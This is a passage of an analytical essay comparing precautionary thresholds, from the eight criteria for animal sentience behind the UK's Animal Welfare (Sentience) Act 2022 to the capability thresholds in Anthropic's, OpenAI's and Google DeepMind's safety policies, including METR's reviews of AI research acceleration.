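| 4. Response to drugs | Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change its reaction to harm in a way that fits reduced pain |
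| 5. Motivational trade-offs | It weighs avoiding harm against gaining a reward |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | It tends or guards the part of the body that is hurt |
| 7. Associative learning | It learns to link harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm |
| 8. Valuing painkillers | When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics |

The team adapted a list of criteria that Smith and Boyd had published in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. One of the old criteria required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might regulate pain with other chemicals. Another required only a reaction similar to a human's, which a reflex could satisfy, since people who touch a hot stove pull their hand away before they feel the pain. As a check on the new list, the team noted that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly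 meet any.

The reviewers rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" meant that no reasonable doubt remained, and "high" that they were convinced despite some doubt. "Medium" meant that they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" meant that there was little evidence either way, so a low rating does not mean that the group probably fails the criterion.

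### Shocks for hermit crabs

The studies behind the fifth criterion show how much judgment these ratings involve. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, prefer some kinds to others, and rarely leave one without another to move into. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood used these preferences to test whether a crab's response to an electric shock is only a reflex. If it is, a crab should leave a preferred shell as readily as any other.

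Elwood (2025) describes the procedure in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*. The experimenters housed some crabs in flat periwinkle shells, which the species prefers, and others in less popular top shells. Wires inside each shell delivered a one-second shock every two seconds at a rising voltage. Most crabs eventually got out, at an average of 17.7 volts for those in the preferred shells and 15.0 volts for those in the top shells.

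Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave crabs ten small shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Eight of the 22 crabs in less preferred shells left them, compared with four of the 33 in preferred shells. The experimenters then offered a new shell to the crabs that had stayed. Shocked crabs approached it sooner, probed it less and were more likely to move in than unshocked crabs. In a further experiment, similar changes appeared a day later, long after any reflex would have ended.

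In 2017 Birch called this work exemplary and thought it enough for decapods to pass BAR. Four years later he and his colleagues had only medium confidence in it. The difference in voltage had a p-value of 0.0465, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but only because the experimenters used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in a single direction. The more common two-tailed test would have given 0.093, which scientists would not normally consider significant. The result with constant shocks was also borderline, at 0.047. The two kinds of shell also have different shapes, so the wires in the poorer shells may have pressed closer to the crab and delivered a stronger shock.

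Elwood and another colleague, Barry Magee, avoided the problem of shape by varying the smell of the water instead of the shell. They raised the shock by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. Only 41 percent of the crabs that could smell a predator left their shells, compared with 80 percent of those that smelled something else and 95 percent of those in plain seawater. Elwood concludes that the crabs were trading off the shock against the danger outside. Birch and colleagues were not persuaded, partly because a strong smell of mussel, which hermit crabs eat, also kept crabs in their shells. The smell clearly affected the crabs' decision, but they were not necessarily weighing one risk against another.

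Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, gave shore crabs shocks inside a dark shelter. The crabs were less likely to use the shelter again if the shock had been strong and the light outside was dim. The 2021 reviewers had low confidence that true crabs, which include shore crabs, make such trade-offs, so this study could strengthen the case by adding to the number of criteria true crabs meet. Even so, Elwood writes that trade-offs "are consistent with the idea of pain but do not prove pain".

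### Five of eight

The reviewers rated the evidence of sentience for each group of animals by counting the criteria that the group met with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight criteria counted as very strong evidence, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence and two as some evidence. The reviewers hold that the law should treat animals as sentient if they meet five or more criteria. For animals that meet three or four, inclusion "may still be reasonable", for example if the evidence is stronger for close relatives.

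| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence |
|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 |
| True crabs | 5 |
| Cuttlefish | 4 |
| Squid | 4 |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 |
| Penaeid shrimps, including king prawns | 1 |
| Nautiluses | 1 |

Only two of the ten groups reach the threshold, but the reviewers recommended protecting all ten. They argued that the gaps in the evidence mostly reflect which animals scientists have chosen to study. They were not confident that any group failed a criterion. A law that covered crabs but not lobsters would also confuse people. Legislators had never demanded separate evidence for each kind of mammal, although much of what scientists know about pain in mammals comes from laboratory rats.

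These are good reasons, but they mean that the recommendations depended less on the threshold than they seem to. For decapods, the recommendation follows Birch's earlier approach of extending evidence from one species to its whole order. But cephalopods are a class, a broader group than an order, and in 2017 Birch had not been willing to extend evidence from octopuses to nautiluses without separate evidence. The reviewers included nautiluses in 2021 mainly to keep the law consistent and simple.

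The count also gives every criterion equal weight, though the reviewers admit that some are stronger evidence than others. An injured animal that seeks out painkillers provides compelling evidence on its own, whereas an animal could easily have nociceptors without being sentient. Some criteria overlap, since the fourth and eighth both concern painkillers. The reviewers decided against numerical weights because any weights would be partly arbitrary, and they call their scheme a rule of thumb. An unweighted count is reasonable if the aim is a rule that officials can follow, but its total is a poor measure of how likely an animal is to be sentient.

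Defenders of the threshold use "strong evidence" to mean evidence strong enough to justify precautions. They do not claim that an animal that meets five criteria is more likely than not to be sentient, partly because unconscious people meet several of the criteria too. There is also dispute over whether the criteria indicate sentience at all.

If animals that meet five criteria have a 20 percent chance of being sentient, protecting them leads to less expected harm as long as failing to protect a sentient animal is more than four times as bad as protecting one that isn't sentient. If the chance is 5 percent, it must be more than 19 times as bad. The reviewers gave neither the chance of sentience nor how much worse one error is than the other, so a government that adopts their threshold accepts some combination of these two values without knowing which.

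### What the 2022 Act attaches to inclusion

On the day the review came out, the government said it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all decapods and cephalopods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The bill became law in April 2022 as the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, which defines "animal" as any vertebrate except humans, any cephalopod and any decapod.

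Being on that list has very few legal consequences. The Act requires the Secretary of State to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee and appoint its members. The committee may publish a report on whether the government is giving "all due regard" to how a policy might harm animals' welfare, and may recommend changes. Its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The Secretary of State must lay a response before Parliament within three months of the report, not counting parliamentary breaks. The Act does not require ministers to accept the recommendations, or the committee to examine any particular policy.

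Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) make clear that animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. The Act applies only to the policies of UK ministers, not those of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish governments. It places no duty on fishermen, restaurants or laboratories, so cooks can still boil live crabs without breaking it. The reviewers had recommended much broader measures, including a ban on declawing crabs and a ban on boiling them without stunning them first when a more humane method is available. Ministers had to decide on each of those measures separately after 2022.

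If crabs feel nothing, including them in the law would mainly waste some of the committee's and ministers' time. But including them may prevent very little suffering even if they do feel pain, because ministers can reject the committee's report. To justify including crabs, the government has to expect the committee to change some policies.

Parliament did not write the five-of-eight threshold into the Act. The Secretary of State can add other invertebrates by regulations that both Houses approve, but the Act does not specify how much evidence this takes. Defra's notes mention only that the minister may use the power if he or she "considers" the animals sentient. Although the threshold is a trigger in the reviewers' scheme, a minister can legally treat it as advice and ignore it.

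The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which the 2022 Act did not change, requires something closer to a finding. Ministers can extend it to an invertebrate only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animal is "capable of experiencing pain or suffering". Birch and colleagues recommended that Defra treat decapods and cephalopods as meeting this test, although they had also written that nobody can be certain whether invertebrates are sentient.

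The government publicly presented the precaution as a scientific finding. Surge's *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry* quotes the animal welfare minister, Zac Goldsmith, as saying, "The science is now clear that decapods and cephalopods can feel pain". The reviewers had made no such claim about king prawns, which met one of the eight criteria. A minister who presents a precaution this way is likely to have trouble if a later experiment suggests otherwise.

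### The argument from birds

Defenders of the five-criteria threshold argue from precedent. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act from a handful of species to warm-blooded animals in general, including birds, though not those used in research or farming. Scientists had much less evidence about birds then than they have now, and by the standards of the 2021 review, birds would have met three of the eight criteria. Scientists had identified integrative brain regions, seen birds respond to painkillers and taught them to avoid unpleasant stimuli. But the evidence on nociceptors was uncertain, and nobody had tested for trade-offs, flexible self-protection or the valuing of painkillers. Most of the research was on pigeons.

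The argument is that birds were rightly given legal protection on modest evidence, and that if three criteria were enough then, five must be enough now.

One reply is that lawmakers needed less evidence for birds because birds were always more likely than crabs or insects to be sentient. The defenders answer that this was far less obvious in 1970, when many psychologists were still behaviorists and many scientists thought that consciousness required a neocortex, a part of the brain that birds lack.

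This answer weakens the objection but does not remove it. Meeting more criteria does not guarantee a higher probability of sentience, because the probability also depends on how likely sentience seemed before the experiments. Birds are vertebrates, and their brains have the same basic layout as those of mammals, whereas the brains of insects and crabs do not. Suppose that a reasonable person in 1970 gave birds a 50 percent chance of being sentient, and that the experimental results were three times as likely if birds were sentient as if they were not. Her estimate should rise to 75 percent. If she gave an insect a 5 percent chance, then even results that were ten times as likely if it were sentient should raise her estimate only to about 34 percent.

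Approval of the 1970 decision may also owe a lot to hindsight. Later research has made the case for sentience in birds much stronger, but this does not show that the evidence was sufficient at the time. A fair test of a threshold of three criteria would include animals that met it but were not sentient, and nobody knows which those are, if there are any. Legislators in 1970 did not apply the eight criteria, which nobody had yet written down. They may have acted out of sympathy, or because protection imposed little burden once they had excluded farms and laboratories.

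If the argument succeeded, it would support a threshold of three at least as well as one of five. It is more useful as a demand for consistency. Anyone who thinks the evidence available in 1970 was enough to protect birds has to explain why better evidence is not enough for another animal, and the only possible reasons are a lower starting probability or a more burdensome form of protection. For the insect in the example, even a 34 percent probability justifies protection if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, regardless of the history of birds.

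### Insects over the threshold

Some insects have passed the threshold. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects, using more than 250 papers. Adults in two orders met six criteria, one more than true crabs had met in 2021. One order includes cockroaches and termites, and the other includes flies and mosquitoes. Both orders met all four neurobiological criteria and showed associative learning. Flies also made trade-offs, and cockroaches protected their injuries.

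Bees, wasps and ants had met four of the criteria. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024) then supplied evidence of a fifth, so a single study may have moved an entire order past the threshold. Most species in that order are tiny, solitary, parasitic wasps, but most of the evidence comes from larger bees and wasps, many of them social. Generalizing from these larger species to the parasitic wasps could easily produce false positives.

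Researchers have responded cautiously. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* (2026) treats cockroach pain as an open question but advises precautions. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, including Birch, urge scientists to rethink how they treat insects in experiments (*Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, 2023). But the threshold was meant to guide legislation. By its terms, the law should now treat adult flies and cockroaches as sentient, but the definition in the 2022 Act excludes them.

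A government that finds it absurd to include flies could raise the threshold to seven. But if it did so only because it disliked the result for flies, the threshold would no longer constrain anyone. The government would also have to explain why true crabs, which meet five criteria, should stay on the list. It would be better to give more weight to the most informative criteria, or to count it against an animal when good experiments show that it lacks a trait. The current count gives a zero both when researchers have shown that a trait is absent and when nobody has looked for it. Any such changes should apply to crabs and octopuses as well as to flies.

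The government could also keep the threshold and choose the action more carefully. Adding flies to the 2022 Act would let the committee comment on policies such as pesticide use, and would do very little harm if flies feel nothing. Requiring a licence for each experiment on fruit flies would burden much medical research, so it would need a higher probability of sentience or a larger expected benefit to the flies. Birch accepted in 2017 that the evidence might one day bring fruit flies within the law. "So be it", he wrote, but he added that research approval would have to be streamlined.

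## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

British ministers can ignore the reviewers' threshold for sentience because Parliament never wrote it into law. Several AI companies have written capability thresholds into their own policies, along with the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. But the same company usually writes the rule, runs the test and must act on the result, and it can change the rule later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its policy before OpenAI and Google DeepMind did and has since revised it eight times.

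### If-then commitments

Anthropic wrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, when language models did little besides chat, to set rules for dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalled that its solution had been the if-then commitment, which requires the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a named level of ability. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in once it knew more.

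The most developed commitment concerns chemical and biological weapons. It depends on whether a model can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Testers judge this indirectly, using substitutes such as biology questions and related but harmless tasks. If the model has the ability, Anthropic must screen conversations with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It must also guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

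Anthropic hoped the policy would make staff build safeguards in time by making them a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that a crossed threshold would provide evidence for persuading governments and other companies to act. For the first purpose, a threshold only has to trigger the safeguards, because a company can protect a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. The second purpose comes close to requiring a finding about whether the model is dangerous, since a legislator or a rival will want to know what Anthropic has discovered.

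Anthropic's early tests were fairly mechanical. The company specified its evaluations in advance and aimed for a sixfold safety margin between a model and the threshold. It dropped both practices in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise margin. Staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This relied more on judgment, but the safeguards were required by default if nobody could make the case.

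The same revision removed an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2023 policy had required them for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but a company that can downgrade a threshold as a model approaches it is less tightly bound than a driver subject to a limit set by Parliament.

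### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It said it could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold.

Anthropic later described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a novice through it, so the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

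That last problem is a strong reason to act before the fact is known, because an institution that waits for a conclusive study of each model will always be studying one that it has already replaced. The downside of a false alarm was also fairly small. Anthropic found that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and their main burden on users is that classifiers sometimes block legitimate work. If there was a 10 percent chance that Opus 4 had the ability, the safeguards were worthwhile as long as a miss was more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would put the ratio lower when a miss could contribute to a catastrophic weapon and a false alarm would mainly disrupt some biologists' work, provided that the safeguards would prevent much of the harm.

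By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reported this in the model's *System Card* (2026), a document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of a second biological threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts who could develop a new weapon.

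Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close a model is to that second threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a trial of the next model, Mythos 5.2, in which teams worked on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Anthropic gathers data and then decides, so he calls its judgments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good. Without a stated number, the trial's results can support Anthropic's judgment about the threshold but cannot trigger a decision automatically.

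OpenAI has also taken precautions against capabilities that it had not confirmed. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development too. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer by itself, as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

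Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. In August 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company released the model with extra safeguards, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold itself. All three companies have taken measures in response to an inconclusive result, and in each case the measures allowed the release to go ahead.

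### What became of the commitment to pause

Pausing is a much greater burden on a company than adding a classifier. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. Version 3.0 of its safety policy removed this unconditional commitment.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Another was that governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. A third was that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights against the world's most capable attackers. RAND described the necessary security as "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security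 agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic therefore separated its plans as a company, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit" to following alone.

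Anthropic's recommendations for developers of models that can automate AI research differ greatly from its own plans. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not help anyone cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state that steals the weights. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, assess its models' behavior systematically, and publish its progress.

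The reasoning about competitors fits the formula for the action probability. If rivals would build the same systems anyway, a pause prevents less harm and is more burdensome. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm when the response is a classifier. If a pause is five times as burdensome and prevents a quarter as much harm, that ratio falls to 1, and the action probability rises from about 5 percent to 50 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, a company could turn on classifiers and decline to pause without being inconsistent.

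But the result depends on how rivals would respond, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. It changed the commitment because it feared that one careful developer would pause while careless ones raced ahead, but it also wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until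 its own precautions are as good as theirs. Outside these cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These conditions reverse the default of 2025, when uncertainty about a model's knowledge of biology was enough to turn safeguards on. Anthropic is now released from its promise to delay if it is uncertain about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

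### A threshold for the speed of AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, each new generation of models could speed it up further, and dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this acceleration, and the company last revised that threshold on July 8, 2026.

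A company can meet the threshold in two ways. The simpler is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Nobody thinks Anthropic's released models can do this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities are improving at double the normal rate. It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to AI doing research or engineering, and not to extra staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

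Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, it would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. If its computing power still only tripled, its algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

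Researchers must therefore become far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress on algorithms depends on researchers' labor and on computers for running experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of computers grows only as usual, labor must increase by the square of the increase in progress, so tripling progress takes about nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that the two figures are surprisingly close, though both are rough.

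The normal rate is harder to define than the doubling. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI has kept it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway one. Anthropic remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

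Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts the Critical level at an AI research agent better than any human scientist, or at a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for fully automating a research team's work and another for substantial acceleration beyond historical rates. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "not reached". A laboratory whose rate of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold while falling far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's.

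### From below two to about two

Anthropic relies on the pace of progress partly because its tests of individual models have become too easy. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5, a model released in June, 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had not yet doubled but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

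The public version of that report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

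METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 had been low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

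METR published a wider study the same day. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates varied a good deal.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
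| METR's overall judgment for October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| METR's main analysis of combined benchmark scores | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The benchmark estimate depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest internal models. People who could see only the released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

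METR's "about twice" also differs slightly from the doubling in the policy. METR compares against a 19-month average, which may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the policy compares against the fastest sustained progress without AI. METR's team also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen to about 1.2 without AI, and 2 is only about 1.7 times 1.2. On a strict reading of the policy, a company in this position has not yet doubled the rate it would expect without AI. Cotra read the same documents and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

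Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed within days. On November 2, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 9 system card for Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it amended its prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Nicholas Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

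Zinner notes that the two November statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz still objects to the system card because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 only days earlier.

### Two ways to read the number

If the threshold is read as a finding of fact, the question in August was whether Anthropic's progress had doubled. The best estimate was a factor of just under 2, and most of the researchers closest to the data leaned towards thinking it had not, so Anthropic could reasonably say it had not met the threshold.

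In 2025 Anthropic turned on safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold. In 2026 it could not rule out that its progress had doubled, and it said so in the private report. But under version 3.4 of its policy, a threshold counts as met only if Anthropic "determine[s]" that it is, so Anthropic did not treat this one as met. The evidence was similarly inconclusive in both cases, and under the rule used for Opus 4, the 2026 threshold would have counted as met.

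How much this matters depends on the harm done by a miss or a false alarm. If there was a 40 percent chance in August that progress had doubled, waiting was the better choice only if a miss was less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The measures attached to the threshold are mostly security research, record-keeping, tests of the models and outside review. They are far less burdensome than a pause, and Anthropic had already adopted many of them as goals in February, so a false alarm would have done little harm. For the same reasons, declaring the threshold met in August would have changed less than its name suggests, and a delay of three months probably did limited harm.

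A company could also apply the 2 mechanically, like the alcohol limit, and act at 2.00 on the chosen indicator but not at 1.97. Such a rule leaves no room for argument about what anyone has determined. But benchmark scores can separate 1.97 from 2 much less reliably than a breath machine can separate 79 milligrams from 81. If the measurement is as likely to be too low as too high, a company whose true acceleration is exactly 2 will get a reading below 2 about half the time. A rule that treated missing a true acceleration of 2 as worse than a false alarm would have to require action at a lower reading.

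The words "observe or expect" move the decision earlier in a different way. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A company that waits to observe a doubling may therefore apply its safeguards one generation too late. In this respect, the November declaration improves on the August report.

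The declaration is still a finding, but about the future. Expecting something usually means thinking it more likely than not, so a company that acts only when it expects a doubling has set its threshold for action at a probability of about 50 percent. That threshold is right only if missing a doubling is no worse than a false alarm. Anthropic has not explained how likely the doubling must be, although it requires only that AI's role be "plausible". The prospectus also does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts, but Anthropic did not let it publish them.

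The declaration's consequences are also unclear. Anthropic must get an outside review when it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed the threshold. But it had just said that its newest released model had not crossed it. The promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence about its competitors. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

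### What the commitments achieved

Anthropic's safety policy has had its clearest success inside the company. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, which it needed to comply with ASL-3. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, and it might have built some of the classifiers anyway to protect its reputation or satisfy customers. But the safeguards were ready when the evidence about Opus 4 became ambiguous. A policy that required proof that the model had crossed the capability threshold would have allowed Anthropic to release it without them.

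A capability threshold can also trigger a safeguard that has a gap in it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in August a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold does not reveal such a gap. Finding one requires a separate check of the safeguards.

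OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies built similar classifiers for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic believes the voluntary policies helped shape these rules. The rules require each company to have a framework and explain it, but they do not require all companies to adopt the same safeguards at the same threshold.

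Anthropic expected that reaching a threshold would persuade others of the danger, but it concluded in February 2026 that this had mostly not happened. Its doubt about whether its models had crossed the biological threshold made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Precaution was a good reason for Anthropic to protect its own model, but it gave competitors little reason to do the same. A competitor less worried about missing a danger, or more worried about unnecessary safeguards, could look at the same results and decide to wait. Anthropic also blames the political climate, so clearer evidence might not have been enough.

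Outside review could make the evidence more persuasive, and it has already corrected the company's account. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from earlier in 2026, agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, METR showed that "less than a factor of 2" had concealed a figure of 1.97. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements and interviews with researchers, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the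 work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. The redactions also keep those laboratories from seeing much of the evidence that might persuade them to slow down.

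## The view that a test must first be shown to track the fact

Some scientists want researchers to show that a test tracks the underlying fact before a law attaches consequences to the result. They doubt that the usual tests for pain in fish and crabs have any bearing on pain. By contrast, few people doubt that a model's answers about laboratory work have some bearing on how much it could help in a laboratory, though Anthropic's biological tests may be imprecise.

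In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes*, Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2024) accept that the welfare of fish and aquatic invertebrates matters, but argue that regulating it requires scientifically validated criteria. On this view, a threshold on an uninformative test makes fish farmers and laboratories pay for protections that may benefit nobody. It also makes those protections seem scientific, so they are harder to challenge than if they were openly based on a guess.

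*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) reports that in 2019 several of the same scientists warned that more welfare rules for fish farms would leave society less able to feed a growing population. The scientists also argued that people should look after fish properly whether or not fish feel anything, so they object to basing the rules on sentience.

### Results that carry no information

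The complaint about uninformative tests has a simple mathematical core. Let p be the probability that the fact holds before the test, s the chance of a positive result if it holds, and f the chance of a positive result if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after a positive result is:

p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

If s and f are equal, they cancel and leave p, so a result that is equally likely whether or not the fact holds does not change the probability that it holds. More generally, a positive result multiplies the odds that the fact holds by s/f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The further this ratio is above 1, the more a positive result raises those odds.

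In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where 100 have the property and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a test that flags 40 percent of cases at random produces 60 misses and 360 false alarms, for a total of 1,560 units of harm. Acting in every case produces 900 units, and never acting produces 2,000. The total for a random test always falls between the totals for those two policies, so the institution would do better to choose the less harmful policy without testing.

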